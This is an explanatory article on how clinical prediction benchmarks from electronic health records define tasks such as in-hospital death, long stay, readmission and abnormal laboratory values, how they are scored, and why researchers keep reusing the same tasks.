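# Choosing clinical prediction benchmark tasks: in-hospital mortality, length of stay, readmission and abnormal laboratory values

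## How a hospital record becomes a yes-or-no prediction task

A clinical prediction benchmark is a fixed set of prediction tasks that researchers use to compare models trained on hospital records. For each patient, a model uses the record up to some moment to estimate the probability of a later event, such as dying in hospital, staying a week or longer, being readmitted within 30 days of going home, or having a dangerously abnormal blood test. The researchers then compare these probabilities with what happened. Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) note in *EHRSHOT*, a benchmark from Stanford University, that many earlier benchmarks reuse the same core set of events, chiefly death in hospital and long stays.

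### What the record holds

A prediction task starts with the electronic health record (EHR), the dated digital record of a patient's diagnoses, tests, drugs, procedures and visits. Its structured part is a list of coded events and leaves out images and doctors' free-text notes. In the files that Wornow and colleagues released, each row records one event, such as a potassium test or a prescription. The row gives a patient number, a start time and a code from a medical vocabulary, plus a value, a unit and a visit number where these apply. The files contain 41.6 million rows for 6,739 patients.

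Hospital staff record data for bedside work, reimbursement and national quality reporting rather than for research, and the tests in a record depend on the patient's condition and the hospital's procedures (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation*). If a record has no potassium value for Tuesday, probably nobody ordered the test.

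Four collections recur in the literature:

| Collection | Hospital | Patients | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | 364,627 | 2008–2022 |
| Stanford | Stanford Health Care and Lucile Packard Children's Hospital, California | 3.67 million | 1990–2023 |
| SickKids | The Hospital for Sick Children, Toronto | 1.8 million | 2018–2023 |
| Columbia | Columbia University Irving Medical Center, New York | about 6.7 million | 1986–2023 |

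Outside researchers can obtain MIMIC-IV under a data use agreement. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024), in *MIMIC-IV*, included only people who had entered the emergency department or an intensive care unit (ICU), so its 546,028 hospital stays lean towards emergencies. To protect privacy, they shifted each patient's dates by a random number of days, which preserves the intervals within a record, and removed deaths more than a year after the last discharge. SickKids and Columbia do not release their records, and Stanford's public benchmark contains only a small sample of its records. Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, count an average of 118.4 distinct events a year at Columbia and 28.6 at Stanford, and suspect that recording habits explain part of the gap.

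### The parts of a task

To turn a list of events into a task, a question with a right answer, researchers define several things in advance. The cohort is the set of patients or admissions that remain after exclusions. The prediction time is the point after which the model may not use any of the record. The observation window is the period before that point from which the model may use data, and it can be a single day or the patient's whole history. The prediction window is the period after the prediction time in which researchers look for the outcome. The label rule defines what counts as the outcome, which determines whether each case is labeled yes or no. Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021) lay out most of this vocabulary in *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*. They also allow for a gap before the prediction window opens, so that a model might forecast an event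 8 to 12 hours ahead and ignore anything sooner.

A badly chosen prediction time can make a model look much better than it is. Lauritsen and colleagues trained models to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from the same hospital data arranged in four ways. Setting the prediction time a fixed period before sepsis began gave the best AUROC (a ranking score, explained below), 0.91, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the other three. Ward staff do not know in advance when sepsis will begin, so they could not choose that moment to run the model, and the researchers concluded that this model had little or no clinical value. The tasks on death, long stay and readmission mostly avoid this problem because their prediction times are set relative to admission or discharge.

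A model's inputs can leak information from the future. Albu and colleagues warn that coders usually enter diagnosis codes after the patient has gone home, and that the codes do not show when a doctor made the diagnosis. If the database files such a code under the admission date, a model predicting on the first evening can use a diagnosis that doctors made a week later. Wornow and colleagues guard against this by moving billing codes to the end of the visit. Excluding patients from the cohort because they later died also uses information that nobody had at the prediction time.

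### One admission, four labels

Take an invented patient, a woman of 71 with heart failure and weak kidneys.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Mon 3 March, 14:10 | Admission through the emergency department, short of breath |
| 15:00 | Potassium 5.8 mmol/L (millimoles per litre) |
| 18:30 | First dose of a diuretic |
| Tue 4 March, 09:30 | Potassium 7.2 mmol/L |
| 10:00 | Emergency treatment to lower it |
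| 16:00 | Potassium 5.9 mmol/L |
| Wed 5 March, 08:00 | Potassium 5.1 mmol/L |
| Mon 10 March, 15:00 | Discharge home |
| Thu 13 March | A coder enters "acute kidney injury" |
| Wed 2 April | Second admission |
| Sat 5 April | Death in hospital |

Her labels follow the rules for the eight tasks in *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model* (Guo, Fries and colleagues, 2023). The prediction time is midnight at the end of the admission day, and the window runs until discharge. For readmission, the prediction time is midnight on the day of discharge, and the window is the next 30 days. High potassium means a result above 7 mmol/L.

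For the March admission, the death label is no because the patient left alive and died during a later stay, in April. The long-stay label is yes because her stay, measured in hours, exceeded the threshold by 50 minutes. If she had been discharged before lunch, the label would have been no, even with the same illness. The high-potassium label is yes because her potassium was 7.2 on Tuesday, and the readmission label is yes because she came back after 23 days.

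If the prediction time moves from Monday midnight to Tuesday midnight, the result of 7.2 is already in the past. Guo and colleagues exclude admissions in which the outcome has already happened, so she drops out of the potassium task. Without that exclusion, her label would become no, because no later result passes 7, and training on her record would push the model to treat a potassium emergency as a sign of low risk. Her labels for death and long stay do not change, but both predictions can now use a day of alarming results.

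Changing the prediction time has a larger effect on other patients. A patient admitted on Monday and discharged on Tuesday evening counts as a no for death and long stay at the earlier prediction time, but is excluded from both tasks at the later one. A patient who died at noon on Tuesday counts as a yes for death at the earlier time and is also excluded at the later one. Published tasks differ at least this much. For example, Jeanselme and colleagues predict death and long stay 48 hours after admission, and only for patients with at least two years of earlier records.

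Readmission has its own prediction time, which researchers have also moved by a day. *PORTER* (2026), a newer model that its developers tested on SickKids and MIMIC records, predicts readmission at 23:59 on the day before discharge. The invented patient's label stays yes, but the model's input leaves out her last day in hospital, including any drugs she went home with.

### Why yes or no

Guo and colleagues say they use binary labels because the format is standard and suits the kind of model under test. Binary labels also let researchers score predictions of death and abnormal potassium on the same scale and average the scores.

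A yes-or-no label discards severity and timing. Wornow and colleagues define their potassium task with four grades, from normal (up to 5.5 mmol/L) to severe (above 7), with a prediction made immediately before each result. The invented patient would contribute four cases, graded mild, severe, mild and normal. But for their own baseline experiments, Wornow and colleagues merged every abnormal grade, so her labels become yes, yes, yes and no, and the 7.2 that called for emergency treatment gets the same label as the 5.8 that did not. Similarly, a patient who dies on the second day and one who dies on the fortieth both get a yes for death, and a stay of seven days and 50 minutes gets the same label as a stay of ten weeks.

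Other formats keep this information. Survival analysis models the time until an event. *One Loss to Rule Them All* (2026) includes tasks that require predicting a laboratory value itself, such as glucose or creatinine, four hours ahead. Jeanselme and colleagues list the lack of both kinds of task as a limitation of their benchmark.

### Scoring the forecasts

Prevalence is the share of cases in a cohort whose label is yes. In Guo and colleagues' data, the prevalence of death in hospital is 0.6% at SickKids and 3.6% in MIMIC. For long stay it is 16.1% at SickKids and 27.7% in MIMIC, and for potassium above 7 mmol/L it is 0.9% at both. Researchers can also change prevalence by sampling. Wornow and colleagues discarded negative cases from their rarer tasks until there was about one positive for every five negatives, whereas Jeanselme and colleagues deliberately kept the natural proportions.

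The main score reported is usually the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive case gets a higher predicted risk than a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because only the ranking counts, dividing every predicted risk by 100 would not change the AUROC, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) note in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They add that no AUROC value is high enough to call a model useful.

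Two models with the same AUROC can produce very different ratios of false to true alarms if the outcome is more common in one setting than the other. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 admissions and a prevalence of 1%, so 100 positives and 9,900 negatives. It picks a risk threshold (the predicted probability above which staff act) at which the model flags 80% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, the model has a high AUROC of about 0.93. It flags 80 admissions correctly and 990 wrongly, or about 12 false alarms for each true one. At a prevalence of 20%, the same model with the same AUROC would produce 1,600 true alarms and 800 false ones.

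Some researchers therefore prefer the AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged patients who turn out positive (7.5% in the example), and recall is the share of positives that the model flags (80%). The AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. For the invented model it is about 0.3 at a prevalence of 1% and about 0.8 at 20%, so nobody can compare AUPRCs between hospitals without knowing the prevalence at each. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, derive how the two scores are related:

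AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × E[FPR(t) / A(t)]

Here π is the prevalence, t is the predicted risk of a randomly drawn positive case, and E is the average over such cases. FPR(t) is the share of negatives that score above t, and A(t) is the share of all cases that do. The AUROC weighs every false positive equally. The AUPRC divides by A(t), which gives extra weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking, where A(t) is small. That weighting can suit a hospital that can help only a few patients, but it has nothing to do with rarity as such, and McDermott and colleagues reject the common claim that the AUPRC is generally better for rare outcomes. Van Calster and colleagues also object that the AUPRC does not directly account for true negatives, the patients a model correctly leaves unflagged.

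Neither score measures calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 50 of every 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of 5% will have the outcome. Guo and colleagues sort predictions into ten equal groups and average the gap between predicted and observed risk, which gives the expected calibration error. This error should be compared with the prevalence of the outcome. A conventional model in their study predicted death at SickKids with an AUROC of 0.89 and a calibration error of 0.013, but only 0.6% of the children died, so the typical error was about twice the average risk. However, a model that gave every child a risk of 0.6% would have almost no calibration error and would be useless for telling which children were at higher risk.

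### How researchers test a foundation model

Researchers first train an EHR foundation model on many patients' records without task labels, which is called pretraining, and then adapt it to particular predictions. The Stanford model CLMBR-T-base, for instance, was pretrained on records from 2.57 million patients to predict the next code in a record. To test it on a task, researchers give it each patient's record up to the prediction time and extract the 768 numbers that represent that patient. They keep the model frozen, which means they don't train it further on the task, and fit a logistic regression to predict the labels by turning a weighted sum of those numbers into a probability. This procedure, called linear probing, takes little compute and shows how much useful information pretraining has already captured in the representation.

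Guo and colleagues compare pretrained models with a count-based baseline, which has no pretraining. For the baseline, they count how often each code occurs in the last day before the prediction time, in the rest of the preceding week and in all the time before that. This gives about 30,000 columns at SickKids and 80,000 in MIMIC, mostly zeros. They then train gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, separately for each task. Averaged over their eight tasks at SickKids, the baseline reached an AUROC of 0.855 and the frozen Stanford model 0.880, a difference that could be due to chance. After further pretraining on SickKids records, the Stanford model reached 0.901, a clear improvement on the baseline. These models therefore differ by only a few hundredths of AUROC, while Lauritsen and colleagues changed the score by more than a tenth just by framing one sepsis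 task differently.

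## Published reasons for choosing benchmark tasks

Researchers who build a benchmark usually explain their choice of tasks in a sentence or two. The earliest explanation comes from a list of ways to save money in American hospitals. Later explanations increasingly refer to earlier benchmarks.

### From a list of savings to four intensive care tasks

In 2014 David Bates, a senior vice president at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, and his co-authors published *Big data in health care*, an article on what American hospitals could do with their new electronic records. They picked out six uses that offered some of the clearest chances to reduce costs. Fierce Healthcare's *6 ways providers can employ predictive analytics*, a trade-press summary, gives the whole list:

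1. High-cost patients
2. Readmissions
3. Triage
4. Decompensation (a patient's condition getting worse)
5. Adverse events
6. Finding the best treatment when a disease affects several organ systems

Readmission is the only item on the list by Bates and his co-authors that appears under the same name in today's common task sets. According to Healthcare IT News' *6 ways big data can lower costs*, they thought that up to a third of readmissions might be preventable and wanted every healthcare organisation to predict which patients would return. They also warned that hospitals would find this hard, because staff have to tailor help to each patient and make sure that the intended patients get it. The list does not include in-hospital death or length of stay.

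Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2017), in *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data*, turned part of the list into a public benchmark. Their complaint was that nobody could measure progress in clinical prediction, because every team used its own data and its own task definitions. They pointed to image recognition, where the winning error rate in a shared contest, ImageNet, fell from 28% in 2010 to 3% in 2016. For data they used MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV, which covers only intensive care. Four of the six uses line up with their four tasks:

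| Use on the 2014 list | Task | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Death in hospital, predicted once, early in the ICU stay | Death rates are highest in ICUs, and finding patients at risk early is key to better outcomes |
| Decompensation | Death within 24 hours, predicted every hour | Rapid response teams depend on alerts about deteriorating patients |
| High-cost patients | Remaining length of stay, predicted every hour | Length of stay drives hospital costs, and wards need it to plan staff and beds |
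| Treatment of multi-organ disease | Which of 25 conditions the patient had | Useful for assembling study groups, adjusting for risk, surveillance and diagnosis |

The benchmark tasks only loosely match the proposed clinical uses. Bates and colleagues wanted help with choosing treatments, but the corresponding task is only to identify which conditions a patient had, using data from the entire ICU stay. Harutyunyan and colleagues explain that the diagnosis codes in MIMIC-III have no timestamps, so they could not know when a doctor made each diagnosis. For decompensation, they adopted the usual test of early warning scores (point systems that nurses calculate from vital signs), which is whether the patient dies within a fixed time. As a result, two of the four tasks have death as their outcome. The uses involving readmissions and adverse events have no corresponding tasks.

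Harutyunyan and colleagues also chose the four tasks for a technical reason. They wanted to train a single neural network on all of them at once, so they needed tasks with different types of output. The outputs are one yes or no per stay, a yes or no every hour, a number every hour, and a set of 25 labels.

Other researchers used some of the four tasks more than others. In a later version of the paper, Harutyunyan and colleagues list six studies that used their code to predict death, three for length of stay, three for the patient's conditions, one for decompensation, and one that tried all four tasks. Another team used the code to predict readmission, which the benchmark did not include.

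### One outcome from each domain

In *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018) wanted to know whether one method could make very different predictions without a hand-picked list of variables for each. They therefore chose one outcome from each of four domains. Death was an important clinical outcome, readmission within 30 days was a standard measure of the quality of care, a stay of at least seven days measured resource use, and the full set of discharge diagnoses was meant to measure how well the model could identify a patient's problems. They used data from 216,221 adult hospital stays at two academic medical centres, including stays outside intensive care.

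This is a reason to choose outcomes that differ from one another, but other outcomes would have served equally well. Hospital-acquired infection, for instance, is also a measure of quality. But the three yes-or-no outcomes had a practical advantage because each already had a conventional prediction score. Rajkomar and colleagues could therefore compare their networks with an early warning score for death, a modified version of the HOSPITAL score for readmission, and an existing model for long stays.

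Predicting whether a stay would be long was also easier than predicting how much of it remained. Harutyunyan and colleagues got their worst results of the four tasks when predicting remaining length of stay. To compare their model with the networks of Rajkomar and colleagues, they added up its probabilities for stays of a week or more, and they found this yes-or-no version more tractable. They still called the fine-grained forecast an important goal, but most of the newer benchmarks discussed below test only predictions of whether the stay will reach or pass a week.

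### Organ failure in Bern

Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues, in *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark*, reported in 2021 that they knew of only one standardised benchmark on openly available intensive care time series, the one by Harutyunyan's team. Their own uses more than 33,000 admissions to the intensive care department of Bern University Hospital, to which one of the authors belonged. They defined six tasks together with clinicians and set out to cover the major organ systems:

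- **Circulation:** will it fail in the next 12 hours?
- **Breathing:** will it fail in the next 12 hours?
- **Kidneys:** how much urine will the patient produce in the next two hours?
- **General state:** will the patient die in the ICU, which diagnostic group does the patient belong to, and how much longer will the stay last?

The model repeats the two failure forecasts every five minutes, but only while the patient is not already in failure. Yèche and colleagues had alarm systems in mind, and these tasks resemble alarms much more than a single estimate of the risk of death does. They kept the mortality and remaining length-of-stay tasks from the earlier benchmark, citing reproducibility. Some of the six tasks were therefore chosen because of what intensive care staff watch for, and two at least partly because another team had used them.

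The benchmarks for EHR foundation models described here do not include the organ tasks. One likely reason is that the Bern department recorded most vital signs every two minutes, more often than an ordinary ward does.

### How the set passed from paper to paper

The EHRSHOT benchmark of Wornow and colleagues has 15 tasks. Three involve predicting operational outcomes (long stay, readmission within 30 days and transfer to the ICU), and five concern laboratory results (low platelets, high potassium, low blood sugar, low sodium and anemia). Six involve predicting whether a patient will receive a new diagnosis, such as lupus or pancreatic cancer, within a year, and one involves predicting chest X-ray findings. Wornow and colleagues chose the tasks "based on clinician input as well as alignment with prior benchmarks". For the prior benchmarks, they cite a paper by Harutyunyan's team and an earlier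 study of EHR foundation models by Guo and co-authors.

Wornow and colleagues knew that benchmarks tend to reuse the same tasks. They compare EHRSHOT with 11 earlier benchmarks, of which ten use databases centred on intensive or emergency care and nine have five tasks or fewer. Yet EHRSHOT also includes long stay and ICU transfer, two of the tasks they give as examples of reuse.

Seven of the eight tasks used by Guo and colleagues are also in that set, namely long stay, readmission and all five laboratory conditions. The eighth is death instead of ICU transfer. They give clinical relevance, alignment with previous benchmarks and previous validation work as their reasons. The benchmarks are EHRSHOT and a study that applied adult-trained models to children. The validation work is a study of the limitations of diagnosis codes in machine learning, which probably explains why Guo and colleagues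 have no tasks on new diagnoses, although they do not state the connection.

Ethan Steinberg, Jason Fries and Nigam Shah of Stanford co-wrote EHRSHOT, the Guo study that EHRSHOT cites as a precedent, and the later Guo study that cites EHRSHOT as a precedent. Shah also co-wrote the 2018 paper from Google. A group that wants to compare its models over time has good reason to keep its tasks. But "alignment with previous benchmarks" is then partly alignment with the group's own earlier choices, so it should not count as a second, independent judgement that the tasks matter.

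*EHR-R1* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reuses 14 of the 15 EHRSHOT tasks to test whether a language model trained on Boston records would work on patients from another hospital. *PyHealth 2.0* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free software toolkit with more than 20 ready-made clinical tasks, and measures its speed on predicting death, predicting length of stay and recommending drugs.

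### Operational and laboratory tasks

Guo and colleagues divide their tasks into operational tasks and abnormal laboratory results. Wornow and colleagues use similar headings and add groups for diagnoses and X-rays. Both teams give little explanation for their headings, but operational and laboratory tasks place different demands on a model.

Operational tasks involve predicting the overall outcome of a hospital stay, which managers budget for and regulators compare between hospitals. This outcome depends on the illness and also on how the hospital works, for example on whether a nursing home has a free bed when a patient is ready to leave. Laboratory tasks involve predicting a specific change in the body. To predict high potassium, a model has to detect failing kidneys or the use of a drug that raises potassium, and general signs of severe illness may not be enough.

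The task groups also differ in how much data they provide. In EHRSHOT, each admission gives one case for the long-stay task, which has 2,569 training cases from 1,377 patients. Each blood sugar result is a separate case, so the blood sugar task has 122,108 training cases from 2,054 patients. Wornow and colleagues describe readmission as well studied and abnormal laboratory values as less explored, so the laboratory group also extended the benchmark beyond well-studied tasks.

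Researchers do not consistently classify these tasks as clinical or operational. Several members of the Toronto team behind the eight tasks published a much larger set in *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026). That paper lists death, long stay and readmission under "clinical outcomes", although the 2023 paper had called all three operational. Jeanselme and colleagues at Columbia describe all three as patient prognoses, but in the same paper they also call death an operational task and readmission an outcome of healthcare operations.

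| Benchmark or study | Death | Length of stay | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harutyunyan and colleagues | Primary outcome in acute care | Driver of cost, sign of severity | No task |
| Rajkomar and colleagues | Clinical outcome | Resource use | Quality of care |
| Yèche and colleagues | General patient state | General patient state | No task |
| Wornow and colleagues | No task | Operational | Operational |
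| Guo and colleagues (2023) | Operational | Operational | Operational |
| Jeanselme and colleagues | Prognosis, also operational | Prognosis | Prognosis, also operational |
| Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) | Clinical outcome | Clinical outcome | Clinical outcome |

It is hard to tell which use a mortality benchmark is testing, because people would use the same prediction for different purposes. A doctor might take a high predicted risk as a reason to talk with the family about the goals of care, while a manager might use the predictions to compare death rates between wards with sicker and healthier patients.

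The labels matter most when researchers average scores within a group, as Wornow and colleagues do. Their operational average covers long stay, readmission and ICU transfer. Comparing it with an average of the three operational tasks in the 2023 Guo study would mean comparing a set that includes ICU transfer with one that includes death. ICU transfer depends partly on how many intensive care beds a hospital has and on its rules for using them, so one average could easily rise while the other fell.

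### The case for keeping the old tasks

The main argument for reusing tasks from earlier benchmarks is comparability. If every team defines its own outcomes, a model may score higher only because its task was easier. Harutyunyan and colleagues built their benchmark to make results comparable, and Yèche and colleagues kept two of its tasks for much the same reason.

The old tasks also have fairly objective labels. A hospital database stores the times of admission and discharge and usually the date of death, so two programmers who agree on a rule should get the same labels. Labels for diagnoses are less objective. For their 11 disease tasks, Jeanselme and colleagues used definitions that other researchers had validated clinically, rather than diagnosis codes alone, with extra timing rules for each disease.

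Finally, these tasks take little work to prepare. Rajkomar and colleagues repeat the common estimate that 80% of the effort in building an analytic model goes into preparing the data, and a task that needs only a few timestamps avoids some of that work. Ready-made code reduces it further. Wu and colleagues report that their toolkit cuts the code needed to prepare a task from more than 129 lines to fewer than nine. Nearly every hospital also records admissions, discharges and deaths, so researchers can repeat the tasks elsewhere.

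A drawback of making a benchmark task easy to use is that people can work on it without knowing whether it matters. Harutyunyan and colleagues saw it as an advantage that anyone with access to the data could reproduce their experiments "without extensive knowledge of medicine or clinical data". Wu and colleagues also want to make such research more accessible, but they warn that researchers without clinical experience may waste effort and computing power on the wrong problems.

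Wornow and colleagues concede that the tasks in their own benchmark "may not be the most clinically meaningful", but defend them as a reproducible and rigorous way to compare technical approaches. This defence is reasonable for that purpose. If two teams pretrain models on the same records in different ways, the long-stay task can help show which model extracted more information, even if no hospital would ever act on the forecast. But it can't show that the better model would help patients, so that claim needs other evidence.

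Results are also only partly comparable, because researchers often reuse a task's name without its definition. Jeanselme and colleagues complain that definitions of cohorts and of outcomes such as death in hospital vary so widely between publications that nobody can compare the results. Rajkomar and colleagues had already found direct comparison with other studies difficult, and ran older scores on their own data instead. Even the two closely related task sets, EHRSHOT and the 2023 Guo study, differ in how abnormal a laboratory result must be to count. Sharing task names therefore makes results much less comparable than sharing code and data would.

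### Longer lists of forecasts

Columbia's benchmark has 14 tasks. Three are the familiar predictions of death, long stay and readmission, and the other 11 concern diseases. None concerns laboratory values. Jeanselme and colleagues say they wanted tasks and cohorts that match clinical uses, and their main innovation is in the cohorts. For each disease, they include only patients whose earlier recorded diagnoses count as risk factors for it.

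Suppose a researcher tests a stroke model on everyone who visits a hospital, including thousands of healthy 25-year-olds. The model can score well just by ranking old people above young ones, which every doctor can do unaided. If the cohort contains only patients with high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat, age separates them less well, and the model has to rely on less obvious differences. The score will probably fall, but it will reflect performance on patients about whom a doctor might be unsure. Jeanselme and colleagues accordingly say that at-risk cohorts make the tasks both harder and more useful. They also say that the benchmark uses old records and does not measure any effect on clinical decisions.

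The 2026 set from SickKids has 74 tasks. Guo, Lee and colleagues took them from clinical uses developed under PREDICT, a SickKids programme for using its data in care, and from earlier requests for the hospital's data.

| Group | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Abnormal laboratory results | 44 |
| Giving a type of medication | 10 |
| Imaging | 8 |
| Procedures | 7 |
| Death, long stay, readmission | 3 |
| Blood transfusions | 2 |

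This reason is the closest in these papers to evidence of demand, since somebody at the hospital had a use in mind or had asked for the data. The evidence is still weak, because people may request data for a research project or an audit, and a request does not show that a forecast would change anyone's care. The number of tasks also overstates their variety, because one blood test can produce two tasks, one for high values and one for low.

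Unlike the older tasks, the 27 tasks on medications, imaging, procedures and transfusions forecast what staff will do. A blood bank could use transfusion forecasts to plan its stock. However, a model that correctly predicts scans has learned when doctors at SickKids order them, which may or may not be when patients need them.

When Guo, Lee and colleagues moved to the public MIMIC-IV data, they could define only 13 of the 74 tasks: death, long stay, readmission and ten laboratory results. They lost all the tasks on scans, drugs, procedures and transfusions. Columbia's list shrank from 11 diseases to three on the same data, partly because MIMIC-IV has a high proportion of emergency cases. So the same tasks recur partly because public data support them.

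### Benchmarks that test actions

Some newer benchmarks test whether language models, which read a record as text and write an answer, can choose the next step in a patient's care. EHR-Bench, which Liao and colleagues built from MIMIC-IV, has 42 tasks. Eighteen are traditional yes-or-no forecasts of death, readmission, length of stay, transfers and severe events. In the other 24, called decision-making tasks, the model must name the appropriate next step, such as which tests to order, which treatment to give, or where to transfer the patient. Liao and colleagues argue that earlier work was too narrow for the range of questions doctors use records to answer.

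To score a decision-making task, they compare the model's list with the one in the record, and only exact matches count. Suppose the staff ordered four tests and the model names five, three of which are among the four. Its precision is 3/5 and its recall is 3/4. The F1 score, which combines the two, is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The researchers let the model choose from a pool of the right answers and 100 random alternatives, to make the test fair to models that have never seen the hospital's vocabulary. Many of the random alternatives are probably easy to reject, which makes the choice simpler than it would be on a ward.

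A larger problem is that EHR-Bench counts whatever the staff did as the right answer. A model scores lower if it omits an unnecessary test that they ordered or suggests a necessary one that they missed. The model that Liao and colleagues trained on records from the same Boston database reached an average F1 of 0.67 on these tasks, against 0.35 for the next best model. That gap may partly reflect better clinical reasoning and partly familiarity with what doctors at this hospital usually order, but EHR-Bench cannot show how much each contributes.

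*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from real electronic consultations, in which a family doctor sends a question to a specialist, who reads the patient's record and writes back with recommendations. The Stanford researchers turned these consultations into 100 tasks across 21 specialties, and a panel of 11 physicians reviewed them in several rounds. Each task runs in a working copy of a record system, with altered data from real patients. The model has to search the record, reach a judgement, place orders or prescriptions and write a note, which takes an average of 27 calls to the system's tools.

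Liu and colleagues split the tasks into 670 checkpoints. For a patient with an irregular heartbeat, one checkpoint might test whether the model correctly calculated the standard stroke risk score from the diagnoses in the record, and another whether the system now contains a prescription for the right drug at the right dose. A program can check the prescription directly, while a second language model grades most of the reasoning and the notes against a checklist. This tests actions more strictly than MedAgentBench, an earlier benchmark with 300 tasks written by clinicians. Liu and colleagues describe most of those tasks as single steps, such as looking up one laboratory value or placing one order.

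GPT-5.5, the best of the 12 models tested, completed 46% of the tasks on a single attempt but only 28% in all three of three attempts. With 100 tasks, chance alone could move the 46% by about ten percentage points either way, so the benchmark can distinguish good models from poor ones but not two with similar performance.

PhysicianBench has few tasks because each one took so much work. The team had to prepare a patient record, instructions, tests and a reference solution for every task, then get physicians to check them. Developers can compute tens of thousands of long-stay labels from a few timestamps per stay without that work. PhysicianBench also requires a model that can use software and write. EHR foundation models like those Wornow's and Guo's teams test cannot place orders, so their developers still have to judge them by their forecasts.

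## Definitions of in-hospital death, long stay and readmission

In-hospital death, long stay and readmission have no standard definitions in this literature. Researchers choose whose admissions to include, when the model makes its prediction, and what to do with patients who die or go home before then. The table compares those choices in six task sets. The prevalences for EHRSHOT, Stanford's public benchmark, come from its *Benchmark Tasks* web page. Where a cell gives two prevalences, the first is for SickKids and the second for MIMIC.

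| Outcome | Source | Cohort | Prediction time | Window or rule | Main exclusions | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Harutyunyan and colleagues | Adults in intensive care, Boston | 48 hours into the ICU stay | Until hospital discharge | ICU stays under 48 hours; admissions with several ICU stays | 13.2% |
| Death | Rajkomar and colleagues | Adults, two US hospitals | 24 hours after admission | Until discharge | Stays under 24 hours | 2.3% |
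| Death | Guo and colleagues | SickKids and MIMIC, one admission per patient | Midnight ending the admission day | Until discharge | Death or discharge before the prediction time | 0.6%; 3.6% |
| Death | *PORTER* | SickKids and MIMIC, all admissions | 23:59 on the admission day | Until discharge | Death or discharge before the prediction time | 0.6%; 3.0% |
| Death | Jeanselme and colleagues | Columbia patients with two years of record | 48 hours after admission | Until discharge | Stays of 48 hours or less | – |
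| Long stay | Rajkomar and colleagues | As for death | 24 hours after admission | At least 7 days | As for death | 23.9% |
| Long stay | Guo and colleagues | As for death | Midnight ending the admission day | At least 7 days | As for death | 16.1%; 27.7% |
| Long stay | *PORTER* | As for death | 23:59 on the admission day | At least 7 days | As for death | 22.2%; 29.4% |
| Long stay | Wornow and colleagues | Stanford adults, enriched for rare outcomes | 23:59 on the admission day | At least 7 days | Same-day discharges | 25.3% |
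| Long stay | Jeanselme and colleagues | As for death | 48 hours after admission | More than 7 days | As for death | – |
| Readmission | Rajkomar and colleagues | As for death | Discharge | 30 days, unplanned, same hospital | Stays under 24 hours | 12.9% |
| Readmission | Guo and colleagues | As for death | Midnight ending the discharge day | 30 days | Returns before the prediction time | 6.0%; 0.6% |
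| Readmission | *PORTER* | As for death | 23:59 on the day before discharge | 30 days | Death or discharge before the prediction time | 17.1%; 5.4% |
| Readmission | Wornow and colleagues | As for long stay | Admission day or discharge day (the documents conflict) | 30 days | Same-day returns | 13.0% |
| Readmission | Jeanselme and colleagues | Columbia patients with two years of record | Discharge | 30 days, any cause | Same-day returns; patients without 30 days of follow-up | – |

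### Death in hospital

The prevalence of in-hospital death ranges from 0.6% to 13.2%, and much of that range comes from the choice of cohort. Rates of 13.2% and 3.6% both come from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, in overlapping years. Harutyunyan and colleagues started with 42,276 adult intensive care stays and excluded half, mainly those shorter than 48 hours. The patient died in hospital in 2,797 of the remaining 21,139 stays (13.2%). Guo and colleagues used a wider group of adult inpatients, of whom 1,599 out of 44,055 died (3.6%).

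Counting hours instead of stays also changes the proportion of positive cases. In Harutyunyan's hourly task of predicting death within 24 hours, only 2.1% of 3.4 million cases are positive.

SickKids has the lowest prevalence of in-hospital death, partly because most children in hospital survive. Its cohort also excludes newborns under 28 days old, who probably have some of the highest death rates in a children's hospital.

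The model in the earlier example would raise about 21 false alarms for each true one at a prevalence of 0.6%, but fewer than one at 13.2%. Rajkomar and colleagues report a similar measure for their two general hospitals, where 2.3% of patients died. To catch 80% of the deaths, staff would have had to check seven or eight flagged patients per death using the neural networks, and 14 or 15 using the older warning score.

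When deaths are rare, models are also harder to compare. Guo and colleagues set aside 15% of patients for testing, which left about 32 deaths in the SickKids test set. Their count-based baseline had an AUROC of 0.893 on that set, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.815 to 0.953. In MIMIC, where the test set had about 240 deaths, the interval was narrower, from 0.886 to 0.922.

#### When the model makes its forecast

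Later forecasts are usually more accurate because the record contains more information. Rajkomar and colleagues tested this on a fixed group of patients by including only stays of at least 24 hours. Their AUROC for death was 0.90 at both hospitals at admission, and 0.95 and 0.93 a day later. Forecasts made 24 hours before admission scored 0.87 and 0.81, but hospitals could not use these as they stand because they would need to know who would be admitted the next day.

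Guo's midnight rule gives the model a different amount of information for each patient. A patient who arrives at 00:30 has almost a full day of tests by the prediction time, whereas one who arrives at 23:30 has half an hour. The rule does resemble a program that runs once a night for the whole hospital. Predicting 24 or 48 hours after admission makes the amount of information more equal, but the hospital would have to run the model at a different time for each patient.

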